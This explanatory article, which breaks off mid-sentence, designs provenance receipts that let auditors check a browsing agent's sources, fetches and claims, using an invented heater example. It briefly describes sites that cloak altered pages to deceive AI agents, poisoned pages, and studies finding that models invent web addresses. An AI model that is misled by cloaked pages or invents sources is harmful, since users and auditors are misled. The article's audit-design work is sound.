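# Provenance receipts for web-browsing AI agents: recording sources so that recommendations can be audited

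## What a provenance receipt is and why a list of links is not enough

A provenance receipt is a structured record, kept with one recommendation by an AI agent, of the web pages behind that recommendation and how the agent handled each one. An AI agent here is a language model that can call tools such as a search engine or a page loader and choose its next step based on the results. The receipt lists the pages the agent found, opened, used and rejected, the time of each fetch, what each page contributed and how certain the conclusion is. Someone who has to rely on the recommendation, or who later investigates a bad one, can use the receipt to check the work page by page.

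There is no agreed standard for what a provenance receipt must contain. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an open-source research assistant with a built-in lab notebook, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what to record about an agent run. Commercial search tools for language models attach links to their answers, but those links don't show most of the agent's work.

### From question to recommendation

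Amazon's *Web Search*, a documentation page for the company's Bedrock model service, describes a typical search sequence. The model first decides whether the request needs current information. If it does, the model writes one or more search queries and receives a title, URL and short extract for each result. If the results do not answer the question, the model rewords the query and searches again. It then writes an answer with citations to the sources.

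Reading a whole page is a separate operation. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, the model picks an address, Anthropic's software loads the full text, and the model then answers, optionally with citations. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs searches and fetches and returns the results. It can record exactly which address the model requested and what text came back, but it cannot observe how the model interpreted that text. The text can also differ from what a person would see in a browser. Anthropic's tool does not support sites that build their pages with JavaScript, so a price that a script fills in may never reach the model.

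The order of reading matters too. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, a reasoning model can refine its searches as it reads the results. An early page can therefore determine which later pages the agent looks for, even if none of its text appears in the answer.

Because the work has several stages, a reader cannot tell from a wrong answer alone where it went wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about a synthetic folder of finance documents. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points when the folder held irrelevant documents alongside those with the answers. Sánchez also audited the grading and found that some of the study's conclusions depend on how the answers were graded. In any one failure, the model might have missed the right document, found it without receiving the relevant passage, or misread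 the passage. The grader might also have rejected a good answer. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

### An invented example: the bedroom heater

In an invented example, a user asks a browsing agent on 3 December 2026 for a bedroom heater under 100 euros. The search returns 30 results. The agent tries to open nine of them, uses five, cites four and recommends one heater.

| Page | What it is | What the agent did |
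|---|---|---|
| P1 | The maker's specification page | Used and cited it |
| P2 | A retailer's price page: 79 euros, fetched at 09:14 UTC | Used and cited it |
| P3 | A safety regulator's recall register | Used and cited it |
| P4 | An independent test of March 2025 | Used and cited it |
| P5 | A forum thread | Used it without citing it |
| P6 | A copy of the maker's press release | Opened it, did not use it |
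| P7 | Another copy of the same press release | Opened it, did not use it |
| P8 | An undated list of heaters with affiliate links, which earn its publisher a commission | Opened it, did not use it |
| P9 | A page that failed to load | Tried to open it |

The user sees the name of a heater and four links. The agent never tried to open the other 21 results.

### Citation, log and receipt

A citation only identifies the page an agent offers as its source for a statement. According to OpenAI, each of its citations contains the page's address and title, and the positions in the answer where the cited passage begins and ends. The heater's buyer can use this to open P2 and look at the price, but she will see the current price, which may differ from the price at 09:14 UTC on 3 December. She also cannot learn from the citation that the forum thread P5 played any part. The link is only the agent's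 claim that the page supports the sentence, and researchers who checked such claims have often found them false.

Even a long list of links can leave out information needed for an audit. xAI's *Citations* documentation describes links in the text and a separate list, returned by default, of every source the agent encountered, including some the answer may not refer to. An independent tester's notes, *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, report that OpenAI's interface can also return every address consulted. For the heater, such a list would include both the affiliate page P8 and the recall register P3 without distinguishing between them. xAI compiles its list from successful tool calls, so a failed page such as P9 would presumably be missing, and a reader would not learn that the agent had tried to check something and could not.

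An execution log has a different purpose, which is to record what the software did and in what order. Much of the raw material already exists. For example, a sample response in Anthropic's documentation for its *web search tool* keeps the query, the results (with the age of each page) and the cited answer as separate entries. An engineer could see from a log of the heater run that P9 failed and that P5 arrived intact, but might not be able to tell whether P4 settled a point or was merely included in the model's input. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about logs in general, that a record of events may not show whether any of the evidence supported the claim.

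A provenance receipt connects each statement in an agent's answer to the pages behind it. It also keeps the pages that the agent looked at but dropped, with the reason for dropping them. Sánchez uses "receipt" for the core of this, a trace from each claim to the specific evidence that supports it. An auditor can learn from the receipt what evidence the model based its answer on, but not why the model answered as it did.

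Storing citations and a log side by side is not enough to show that a claim came from the evidence beside it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement by swapping parts between valid records, so that a claim from one run sat beside the evidence of another. Checking the citations and a separate log caught 18 per cent of the transplanted claims, and adding a shared run number to both raised that to 23 per cent. Computing one fingerprint over the claim, the source passage, the version of the source and the sequence of steps caught 99 per cent. The tests assume the records were true when written, so they measure protection against later mix-ups and tampering. The fingerprint would not catch entries that were false from the start.

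Such a check cannot establish that a passage justifies a claim, even when the record is intact and points to the passage correctly. In the same work, the verifier rejected all 144 records whose structure the researchers had damaged, for instance by altering a quotation or reordering events. But it also accepted all 16 claims built to fool a rule that only counted words shared between claim and passage.

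### Support and influence

A source supports a claim when its content justifies the claim. A source influences an output when removing the source would change the output. People tend to use "based on" for both, as in "the answer was based on these pages."

Suppose an agent reports that a museum closes on Mondays and stays open until eight on Thursdays. The museum's website and the city's tourist page both support the Monday claim, but removing either page alone would not change the answer, so neither influences the output by itself. The Thursday hours come from a third page, where the model mistook the café's opening times for the museum's. Without that page, the agent would not have made the Thursday claim, so the page influenced the output even though it supports none of the agent's claims.

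The two relations also need different tests. A person can judge support from the claim and the passage alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that a passage can support a claim even if the agent never read it, and that support does not follow from the agent's having cited the passage, held it in its input or changed its answer because of it. To establish influence, somebody has to run the agent again without the source and compare the answers, because reading the page can't show whether it affected the answer.

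Researchers on language models use a parallel pair of terms, corroborative and contributive. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if its content supports an output, and notes that these sources would be the same if another model had produced the same words. Contributive sources are those that shaped the output, which in that paper means documents in the training data. *ContextCite* (2024) applied the idea to the material a model receives along with a question, which for an agent includes the web pages it retrieves. It gives a practical reason for identifying both kinds of source. When a model misreads a fact, a search for supporting passages may find nothing, but a search for the cause finds the sentence that the model misread.

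It is much less certain how far a model's citations differ in practice from the documents that influenced its answer. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) gives one worked example. The researchers gave a small model ten documents and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as correct. The researchers then removed the documents one at a time and generated the answer again. Seven uncited documents counted as influential, and one of the two cited documents counted as weak.

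The result is suggestive, but the measure is crude. It mostly counts changed words, whether or not the meaning changed. It also labels a document weak only relative to the others in the same set. The scores averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1, so with ten documents, even the "weak" one must have scored about 0.7 or more. A model that rewords its answer after any change to its input would produce much the same numbers. The result still supports the narrower point that a perfect citation check is little help in identifying which documents the output was sensitive to.

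Measured influence will also be rare in receipts because it takes many runs. Ten documents require eleven runs, one with all the documents and one with each document removed, and Faizan and Alharthi switched the procedure off for their full set of 7,405 questions. The heater recommendation, with eight pages that loaded, would need nine runs. Saying that the agent "used" P5 is therefore a weaker claim than saying that P5 influenced the choice of heater, and a well-made receipt records the two separately.

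### Older records and two meanings of "receipt"

Provenance, or documented origin, came to computing largely through databases. Since 2001, database researchers have distinguished between which input rows justify a row in a query's result and where a particular value came from. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a vocabulary for describing things, the activities that used or produced them, and the people or programs responsible. PROV covers much of what an agent does, but a receipt for recommendations also has to record whether the sources support them. PROV has no term for support, as Wang and colleagues point out, because its relations describe how something came about and don't compare the contents of two things.

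Research on scientific computing contributed the distinction between the planned steps of a workflow and the steps that actually ran. This distinction matters more for agents because, as *K-Dense BYOK* notes, an agent can choose its next steps as it goes, and the record has to follow those choices. Software suppliers have built systems that sign each step of a program's construction. Audit trails are far older than any of this work. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) cites Mesopotamian contracts from about 3000 BCE, which were pressed into clay before named witnesses who added their seals, to argue that a record is credible when someone other than the actor writes it.

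Here, a "provenance receipt" is a record that leads from a claim to its evidence, which is how Sánchez and Hu and colleagues use "receipt". Both "provenance" and "receipt" have changed meaning in the past few years. In *Trust by design*, Wee (2026) describes provenance moving from the authenticity of images to what an AI system did and under whose authority. "Receipt" has similarly come to mean a signed record of an agent's action in the projects from 2024 to 2026 that Figuera surveys. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) and *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describe software that signs such a receipt for every tool call.

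Raucle's *Cryptographic Provenance for AI Workflows* (2026), a software vendor's draft standard, uses the term "provenance receipt" differently, to mean a signed record of a single step, such as a model call or a retrieval. The record stores fingerprints of the inputs and outputs, never the text. In the heater example, such a record could show that nobody had altered the entry for the retrieval of P2 since the agent signed it. But nobody could use it to find the price of 79 euros or to learn whether that price affected the recommendation.

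## Choosing the fields and deciding which component writes them

A field belongs in a provenance receipt if someone checking the recommendation would need it to answer a question. The fields proposed below cover four levels: the whole run, each attempt to load a page, each claim in the answer, and the agent's decision about each source. A field is required if a reader could not check the recommendation without it and nobody could reliably recover it later. Other fields are optional.

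### The field list

The harness writes all the run-level fields, once per recommendation.

| Run field | Audit question | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt number and format version | Which recommendation is this, and how should software read the record? | Required |
| User's request | What did the user ask for, including limits such as 100 euros? | Required |
| Answer as delivered | What did the user read? | Required |
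| Start and end times | When did the agent do the work? | Required |
| Model name and version | Which model wrote the answer? | Required |
| Agent version | Which instructions and tools did the agent have? | Required |
| Search tool and its settings | Which search service and region did the results come from? | Required |
| Queries and result lists | What could the agent have opened? | Required |
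| Model settings | Could someone repeat the run under the same conditions? | Optional |

Model settings include the temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies between runs. The model composes the search queries, but the harness runs them, so it can record their exact text.

Each attempt to load a page gets its own fetch record, even if the attempt fails. In the tables from here on, a "rule" is a fixed procedure that calculates a value from other recorded data.

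| Fetch field | Audit question | Status | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and final address | Which page did the agent ask for, and where did the request end up? | Required | Harness |
| Time of the fetch | When did the page read this way? | Required | Harness |
| Status | Did the page load, and if not, what went wrong? | Required | Harness |
| Part passed to the model | Did the model receive the passage that mattered? | Required | Harness |
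| Content hash | Does a copy produced later match the original text? | Required | Rule |
| Route to the page | Which search result or link led the agent here? | Required | Rule |
| Snapshot | What else was on the page? | Optional | Harness |
| Publication date and validity interval | Did the information still apply? | Optional | Rule or model |

The validity interval is the period during which the page's information applies, such as the dates of a sale. A rule can read a date from a labelled field in the page's code. If the date appears only in a sentence, the model has to interpret it.

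A claim record covers one statement in the answer that a source could confirm or refute.

| Claim field | Audit question | Status | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim text | Which statement is under review? | Required | Model |
| Position in the answer | Did the user actually receive this statement? | Required | Rule |
| Source and passage | Where is the evidence? | Required | Model |
| Passage check | Does the passage occur in the text the model received? | Required | Rule |
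| Confidence | How sure was the model? | Required | Model |
| Support verdict | Does the passage justify the claim? | Optional | A person or a second model |

At the last level, the receipt has one entry for every source the search returned. The heater receipt would have 30 entries, and the entries for the 21 results the agent never tried to open would hold only the stage the result reached.

| Decision field | Audit question | Status | Writer |
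|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Did the agent find, open or cite the page? | Required | Rule |
| Used or not used | Did the agent rely on the page? | Required for opened pages | Model |
| Source role | What did the page do in the recommendation? | Required for used pages | Model |
| Exclusion reason | Why did the agent leave the page out? | Required for pages it tried to open but did not use | Rule or model |
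| Measured influence | Would the answer change without the page? | Optional | Rule, from repeated runs |

The harness cannot detect what the model relied on, so the "used" field records only the model's own account. This applies to the forum thread P5 and the rejected pages P6, P7 and P8, but not to P9, because the harness detected that P9 failed to load.

### Observed, computed and model-reported fields

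The harness should write the fields whose values pass through it, such as the address and time of a fetch, because it already has the correct values. A model asked to fill in these fields will produce something in the right format that may be wrong. Rules should fill in any field that anyone could recalculate from the recorded data. The model should write only the fields that need interpretation, such as which passage a claim is based on.

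The receipt has to mark which component wrote each field because an auditor checks each kind differently. She can compare an observed field with other logs and repeat the calculation behind a computed one. For a model-reported field, she has to read the passage herself or run the agent again. Without the marks, she could miss a few doubtful fields among many reliable ones. Suppose a receipt has 90 observed fields, all correct, and 10 model-reported roles, of which five are wrong. An overall accuracy of 95 per cent would conceal the 50 per cent error rate among the roles.

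Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, with an attribute they call provenance origin. An entry is instrumented if the running software emitted it, inferred if a person or a model judged it afterwards, and declared if the agent reported it about itself. Another value, derived, covers links that software computes from the finished record. They consider declared entries the weakest and include the model's written reasoning among them, because that text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Their scheme separates the agent's self-report from a second model's verdict. A receipt can preserve that difference by naming the model that wrote each model-reported field, so that an auditor can see whether the agent assessed its own work.

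The open-source library *pydantic-ai-provenance* already divides the work this way. The software attaches a key, such as d_1, to the result of each source the agent reads, and the model puts that key after the sentence that relies on the source. A rule then compares the sentence's wording with the source's. A developer can add a second model to check whether the source implies the sentence. Comparing words takes little compute, but a check of this kind accepted all 16 deceptive claims in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

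Even an observed field shows only what the harness received. It can establish that the retailer's server returned a page pricing the heater at 79 euros, but not that the shop would have sold it at that price.

Recording the links between steps during the run is also better than reconstructing them later. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentTrails* that ordinary agent logs rarely contain such links, and they built a prototype to recover them. The software adds an exact link when an address or file name from an earlier result reappears in a later tool call. For the heater, the address of P2 would appear first in the search results and then in the fetch request. Weaker matches, such as a shared number or search term, remain candidates, because the "79" in a later query could have come from anywhere. A language model then proposes corrections, and the software rejects any that break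 the order of events. The final record distinguishes exact links, candidates and the model's edits. Wu and colleagues labelled 234 links in ten logs by hand to test the method, but they describe the results only as promising and give no accuracy figures.

### A short receipt for page P2

The following JSON covers the price page P2 and one claim based on it. It groups the fields by the component that writes them, so each label appears once per group. The run-level fields are abridged, and all values are invented.

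```json
{
  "receipt": "heater-0312",
  "format_version": "0.1",
  "run": {
    "observed": {
      "request": "Find a bedroom heater under 100 euros",
      "model": "example-model-2026-11",
      "search_tool": "example-search, region DE"
    }
  },
  "fetch": {
    "id": "P2",
    "observed": {
      "requested_address": "shop.example/heater",
      "final_address": "shop.example/heater",
      "fetched_at": "2026-12-03T09:14:00Z",
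      "status": 200,
      "passed_to_model": "full text"
    },
    "computed": {
      "content_hash": "sha256:4be1...",
      "route": "search 1, result 3"
    }
  },
  "claim": {
    "id": "C1",
    "model_reported": {
      "text": "The heater costs 79 euros.",
      "source": "P2",
      "passage": "Price: 79.00 EUR",
      "confidence": "high"
    },
    "computed": {
      "position_in_answer": "sentence 2",
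      "passage_found_in_source": true
    }
  },
  "decision": {
    "source": "P2",
    "computed": { "stage": "cited" },
    "model_reported": { "used": true, "role": "settles the price" }
  }
}
```

Status 200 is the standard web code for a page that loaded normally. An auditor can learn from this record that the text the model received at 09:14 UTC included "Price: 79.00 EUR", but not whether that price was for the recommended heater or a smaller heater on the same page. A support verdict would address that, and so would a snapshot, which she could read herself. The content hash only lets her confirm that a copy from elsewhere has the same text, since nobody can recover the page from the hash.

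### Fitting the fields to PROV and OpenTelemetry

A developer can take some of the names in the list from PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance vocabulary, which has three main classes: entities, activities and agents. In the heater run, the user's request, the list of results, the text of P2 and the answer are entities. The searches, page fetches and model calls are activities. The browsing agent, the user and the company that operates the service are all agents in PROV's sense.

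PROV connects these with named relations. The text of P2 *wasGeneratedBy* a fetch, and a model call *used* that text. The answer *wasGeneratedBy* the model call and *wasAttributedTo* the browsing agent. An auditor can start from the answer and follow the relations back to the fetch at 09:14.

In the decision table, "used" means that the agent relied on the page. In PROV, however, an activity *used* any entity it took as input, so a model call that received the rejected press release P6 *used* it. A developer who exports a receipt to PROV needs a different name for the table's field, or all eight pages that loaded will appear to have contributed to the recommendation.

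PROV covers little of what happens inside an agent run. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it with classes for the AI agent, each use of a tool, each call to a model, the prompt and the response. Another class holds the model's name, provider and settings. Once a programmer marks a tool in the code and routes model calls through a wrapper, the software automatically captures inputs, outputs, prompts and responses.

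The design comes from a planned system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which an agent helps control a metal 3D printer. The agent's decision about one layer becomes an input to its decision about the next, so a single error can spread. Souza and colleagues give five example queries over the record:

- Which inputs lie behind a decision, back to the first sensor data?
- What did the agent decide for layer 2, with which options and what reasoning?
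- Which prompt and response preceded a surprising decision?
- Which later steps did a decision affect?
- Where did faulty data enter, and how far did it spread?

The PROV-AGENT paper demonstrates these queries on a workflow that imitates the printer, because the live link to the sensors was still under development. All five apply to a browsing agent, and an investigator would use the one about faulty data to ask about a poisoned page. But the queries only follow connections between steps and, as with PROV itself, don't show whether a source supports a claim. PROV-AGENT can therefore supply most of the run and fetch levels, but it needs additions for claims and decisions.

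OpenTelemetry is an open standard, widely used in industry, for recording what running software does. Its basic unit is the span, which records one timed operation, and a trace groups related spans. Many operators already collect these traces, which may contain some of the information a receipt needs.

By default they may contain little. For a call to an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* unconditionally requires only two fields, the type of operation and the model provider. It requires the model name and agent version when they are available, and recommends recording the temperature. An operator has to opt in to record the messages or the agent's instructions, and the document warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes the query text and retrieved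 documents opt-in. The minimum entry for a retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, so even an operator who had opted in could have a record of the heater search that included none of P2's content.

The full list of attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* covers more. It includes a tool's arguments and result, which could hold the address and text of P2. It records the requested model separately from the one that responded, which matters if a general name such as "gpt-4" can refer to several dated versions. It also includes an evaluator's score of a response. It has no attribute for a content hash, a passage's support for a claim, or the reason for an exclusion. Developers can add their own attributes, but other programs won't be able to interpret them.

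These conventions are also unsettled. They have "Development" status, and according to OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, they are now in a separate repository and the old page is no longer maintained. A receipt that borrows their names should state which version it follows.

### Gaps in existing systems and benchmarks

The survey by Wang and colleagues shows that these shortcomings extend beyond PROV and OpenTelemetry. It covers 71 works, 24 of them from 2026, and sorts the links in an agent's record into nine relations by the evidence that would establish each one.

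| Relations | Example from the heater run | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Support, contradict, invalidate | P2's price line justifies the claim of 79 euros | Read and compare both texts; invalidation also depends on dates and on which source has authority |
| Derive | A sentence in the answer rewords the test in P4 | Check whether one text is a transformation of the other |
| Trigger, depend on | A model number found in P1 shapes a search for recalls | Change or remove the suspected cause and run the agent again, unless the software itself started the step |
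| Use, generate, update | A fetch produces the text of P2 | Read the harness's log, though updates sometimes need inference |

As the table shows, a more detailed log improves the receipt only up to a point, because no amount of logging can establish support or dependence. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to log individual steps and spend the remaining budget on making the agent rerunnable and on a consistent procedure for judging support. They argue for this approach without measuring its costs.

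They also identify three gaps. Few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes, such as checking claims, finding faults and auditing. Hardly any report protecting their records against later alteration. None of the benchmarks in their 25-entry catalogue tests the whole provenance chain across evidence, tool calls, memory, safety and recovery from errors.

The gap in benchmarks is the best documented, because the survey rates each benchmark and applies a fixed rule to the ratings. But the researchers assigned the ratings themselves, without an independent second coder. They also found the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they could have missed a suitable benchmark outside that network. The finding about combined purposes has weaker support, because the table behind it lists only each system's main purpose, so a system with several purposes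 could appear to have only one.

Developers therefore probably have no ready-made test of whether their receipts are complete and correct. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring completeness by running the agent in a special harness that logs everything, then counting how much of that log the ordinary record contains. Checking the order of events is easier because it needs no reference log. For example, a claim that cites a page the agent fetched after delivering its answer must contain an error.

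### Minimal receipt or full trace

A minimal receipt holds only the required fields. For the heater, these are nine fetch records, 30 short decision entries and a record for each claim. A person could read all of this text in one sitting. A full trace holds every message to and from the model and every tool call with its complete result.

The trace can grow faster than the number of pages. Suppose the agent opens its eight working pages one at a time, calls the model after each, and keeps the earlier pages in the input. The recorded inputs then contain 1 + 2 + ... + 8 = 36 page texts. A harness can avoid this duplication by storing each text once and referring to it by its content hash. This does not improve privacy, because the trace still holds everything the user typed.

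With the minimal receipt, an auditor could not tell whether P2 listed a delivery charge that took the price over 100 euros, because the receipt keeps only the quoted passage. She would know the version of the agent's instructions but might not have their text, and she could not repeat the run with the same settings. With the full trace, she could check the delivery charge and read the instructions. She still could not tell whether the test in P4 justified the claim about it, or whether the forum thread P5 changed the choice of heater.

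For an ordinary shopping recommendation, the best trade-off is probably the minimal receipt plus two optional fields: the model settings, which take up almost no space, and snapshots of the pages that the agent cited or reported using (five for the heater). However, the choice of which uncited pages to keep depends on the model's own report. If an uncited page influenced the answer and the model didn't report it, the receipt would contain only that page's hash. Where a bad recommendation could do serious harm, the operator should keep the full trace and snapshots of all eight loaded pages.

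## Recording what was fetched and when

The fetch record for page P2 in the short receipt is only a few lines long, but loading a page involves several steps, and each can change what the model reads. If a recommendation gives a wrong price, an auditor needs to know whether the shop published it, it came from an old copy of the page, or the harness garbled it.

### One fetch, step by step

The table follows the fetch of P2, the retailer's price page. As before, the values are invented.

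| Step | What the harness records | Entry for P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Address, time, and the identity and location the harness presented | shop.example/heater, 09:14:00 UTC, "example-agent/1.0", Germany |
| Redirects | Every intermediate address | None |
| Final address | The address that returned the page | shop.example/heater |
| Status | The server's code, or the error if there was no response | 200 |
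| Response headers | File type, compression, age of any cached copy | HTML, gzip, 0 seconds |
| Raw bytes | Size and hash after decompression | 2 MB, sha256:c97a... |
| Rendered page | Whether the harness ran the page's scripts, and a hash of the result | Scripts not run |
| Extracted text | Hash, version of the extraction software, any cut | sha256:4be1..., version 3.2, full text |

A redirect sends the visitor to a different address. Most redirects are harmless, but a shop that stops selling a heater may redirect the heater's page to a general list of heaters, which loads normally with status 200. An auditor who had only the requested address and the status would think the agent had fetched the heater's own page.

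A 404 status means the server has no page at the address, a 403 means it refused the request, and a 429 means it received too many requests. A request that times out, as the one for P9 might have, has no status code, so the harness records the error instead. A 200 does not prove that the page was found, because some sites send it with a page that reads "not found".

Response headers are short labelled values that arrive before the page. The Age header gives the number of seconds a copy has spent in a cache, a store of earlier responses. A page fetched at 09:14 with an age of 7,200 seconds shows the shop's prices as of about 07:14. Other headers can contain login tokens, which the harness should leave out of the record.

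The raw bytes are the page as the server sent it. A browser then runs the page's scripts, which may load more data and insert it into the rendered page, so a hash of the raw bytes does not cover a price that a script supplies. Before the text reaches the model, extraction software removes menus, adverts and code, and may cut a long page short.

The short receipt had one content hash for P2, computed over the text the model received. A second hash, computed over the raw page, helps an auditor who reloads P2 a day later work out where a difference arose. If only the raw hash has changed, the difference is in something like an advert or a visitor counter, and the model would have read the same words. If only the text hash has changed, the page is identical and the extraction software has changed. If both have changed, the page's wording has probably changed, though the auditor needs a stored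 copy to see how.

The two hashes also connect the server's response to the model's input. If the auditor has a stored copy of P2, she can check it against the raw hash, run version 3.2 of the extraction software on it, and check the result against the text hash. She needs the text hash to establish what the model read, and the raw hash to check the copy of the page if she cannot reproduce the extraction exactly.

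An operator can record all these steps only if its own software fetches the pages. With Google's URL context tool, Google loads the pages and passes them to the model. The sample response in Google Cloud's *URL context* documentation lists an address and a retrieval status for each page. In the experiments behind *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, the developer rhyannonjoy found that the interface exposes neither the text given to the model nor the point where Google cut it off. An operator that relies on such a tool can compute neither hash and should mark both as unavailable in the receipt.

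### Several pages at one address

The same address can return different texts, even at a single moment, partly because of caching. According to Google documentation quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site, the URL context tool tries an internal cache first and loads the live page only if the cache has no copy. But according to an August 2025 copy of the Google Cloud documentation, the tool does not fetch live versions at all. In either case, the operator cannot tell from a "success" status how old the text is. When the developer rhyannonjoy requested one video page three times, the third response contained about 22 per cent more tokens, the units of text a model processes. The developer suspected a switch between cached and live copies, but three requests are too few to confirm it.

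An agent can also receive a search engine's copy of a page without contacting the site. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site gave every distinct visitor its own details, so one crawler might read that a person came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites and traced details in the answers back to the visitors that had received them.

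Eighteen chatbots returned traceable details, and ten of those repeated text that the sites had given only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. The researchers then took half the sites offline. After a week, seven of the eight chatbots that had repeated search-engine text in the first stage were still doing so. For these answers, when the chatbot received the text is weak evidence of when the page was last read. A fetch record therefore needs a field for the route (live page, cache or search index) and, where available, the date of the copy.

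Pages also vary with the visitor's country, language settings or account, so a shop may show different visitors a different currency, delivery charge or even price. A harness running in a US data centre may receive a dollar price for a heater that the user would buy in euros. The harness should record its location and language setting, and whether it was logged in.

Some sites give software a different page from the one people see, a practice called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a malicious site could recognise an AI agent by its browser attributes, automation software and network, then serve it an altered page that looks identical to the original. Cloaking also has commercial uses, and Conductor, a marketing-software vendor, names two products designed to help companies serve separate content to people and bots.

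A harness can check for cloaking by loading the same address under several identities. The open-source program tirith does this in *cloaking.rs*, which identifies itself as a Chrome browser, several AI crawlers and Google's crawler, then compares the responses. But a site that recognises the agent by its network could serve the altered page to all of these identities, and the comparison would show no difference. Pages with rotating adverts will also differ without any cloaking, so the comparison works better on extracted text than on raw bytes.

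### Hashes, excerpts, snapshots and archive copies

If all nine pages in the heater run had loaded at 2 MB each, the operator could have kept them in any of these forms:

| What the operator keeps | Space for nine pages | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| One hash per page | 288 bytes | Check whether a copy from elsewhere is identical |
| An excerpt of 500 bytes per page | 4.5 kB | Read the passage, but not the text around it |
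| A full snapshot of each page | 18 MB | Read the whole page and repeat the text extraction |
| A link to a copy in a public archive | Under 1 kB | Open a copy that the operator does not control |

Nine hashes of 32 bytes each take up 288 bytes per recommendation, and adding a second set doubles this to 576 bytes. For a million recommendations, snapshots would need 18 terabytes, while a single set of hashes for each would need 288 megabytes.

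The usual file format for snapshots is WARC (Web ARChive), a standard since 2009. According to Archive-It's *The stack*, a WARC file holds the requests sent to a server and the server's responses, including their full content. The Library of Congress's *Sustainability of Digital Formats* lists eight record types, each with a mandatory date, type and length. Several match steps of a fetch. A "request" record can store the identity the harness presented, and a "response" record can store the headers and raw page. A "conversion" record can store the extracted text, because the specification published by the IIPC, a consortium of web archives, allows for transformed versions linked to the original.

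WARC also reduces duplication. The contents list of ISO's *Information and documentation* standard includes a "revisit" record for content with an identical hash. If another user's search leads to the same specification page P1, the harness can write a short revisit record instead of storing another 2 MB. The fetch record has to state whether the hash covers the compressed or decompressed bytes, because the Python library warcio decompresses stored pages as it reads them, so a hash of the compressed bytes will not match its output.

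A public archive copy costs the operator almost nothing and comes from a party with no stake in the recommendation. However, the archive's software visits the page separately, at its own time and from its own location. An archive could capture P2 at 11:00 with a price of 84 euros while the agent's copy shows a different price, and both copies could be correct.

Archive copies can also change or disappear. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) loaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives 39 times over 14 months. Some pages differed between loads, and at times every sampled page from a particular archive was unavailable. Archives also alter pages by default when displaying them, so *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) computes its hashes over the unaltered HTML and selected response headers, and stores the results in other archives.

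Snapshots of the five pages used for the heater would take about 10 MB, and both hashes for all eight loaded pages would add only 512 bytes. Neither the snapshots nor the hashes would prove to an outsider that the shop's server sent the page, since an operator could make up a page and compute a correct hash of it.

### Dead and invented addresses

Web addresses stop working as sites close or reorganise, which is known as link rot. A language model can also produce an address that never existed. In a 2024 test reported by Nieman Lab, a journalist asked ChatGPT for the *Financial Times* story that broke the Wirecard fraud scandal. ChatGPT returned a plausibly formatted address on the newspaper's site that led to a 404 error. Search Engine Land reported in March 2025 that Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar found invented or broken addresses in more than half of the responses from Gemini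 and Grok 3.

The most detailed measurement comes from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania study of two sets of web addresses. The first set comes from ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in the DRBench benchmark. The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses for this set, but its figures for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number probably includes systems that the researchers left out of the analysis. The second set contains 168,021 addresses from three models' answers to 2,177 questions in the ExpertQA benchmark, covering 32 fields.

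The researchers' software tested each address by requesting it while imitating an ordinary browser. It counted error codes, failed connections and timeouts as not resolving, except for code 403, which usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. It then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. The researchers classed an address as a dead link if the collection had a copy from any date, and as invented if it had none.

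In the DRBench set, 5.4 to 18.5 per cent of each system's addresses did not resolve, and 3.0 to 13.3 per cent had no sign of ever having existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate on both measures. For OpenAI's Deep Research, 10.1 per cent of addresses did not resolve, but about two-thirds of those had once been real pages. For four other OpenAI models, none of the addresses that failed had any sign of ever having existed, so the models had apparently invented them all. The samples for these four models were small, with 296 to 402 addresses each.

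Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search. The pooled rates are 10.7 and 4.8 per cent respectively. But Google's Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 per cent of its own, so the pooled rate reflects Gemini more than deep research agents in general.

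The test can err in both directions. The Wayback Machine does not cover the whole web, so a real page that it never captured counts as invented once the page goes offline. An invented address counts as working if the site responds to every request with some page. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as conservative lower bounds, but that is too strong because some real pages have no archive copy. Their best additional evidence is a check of 600 ambiguous links in a real browser, which found that 89 per cent led to a working page or to a site that was blocking access. This supports their decision not to count such links as failures, but it does not show how many real, unarchived pages they counted as inventions.

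The researchers also tested a remedy, a program called *urlhealth* that checks a web address and labels it live, dead, likely invented or unknown. Three models answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions with access to the program and could replace any links that failed.

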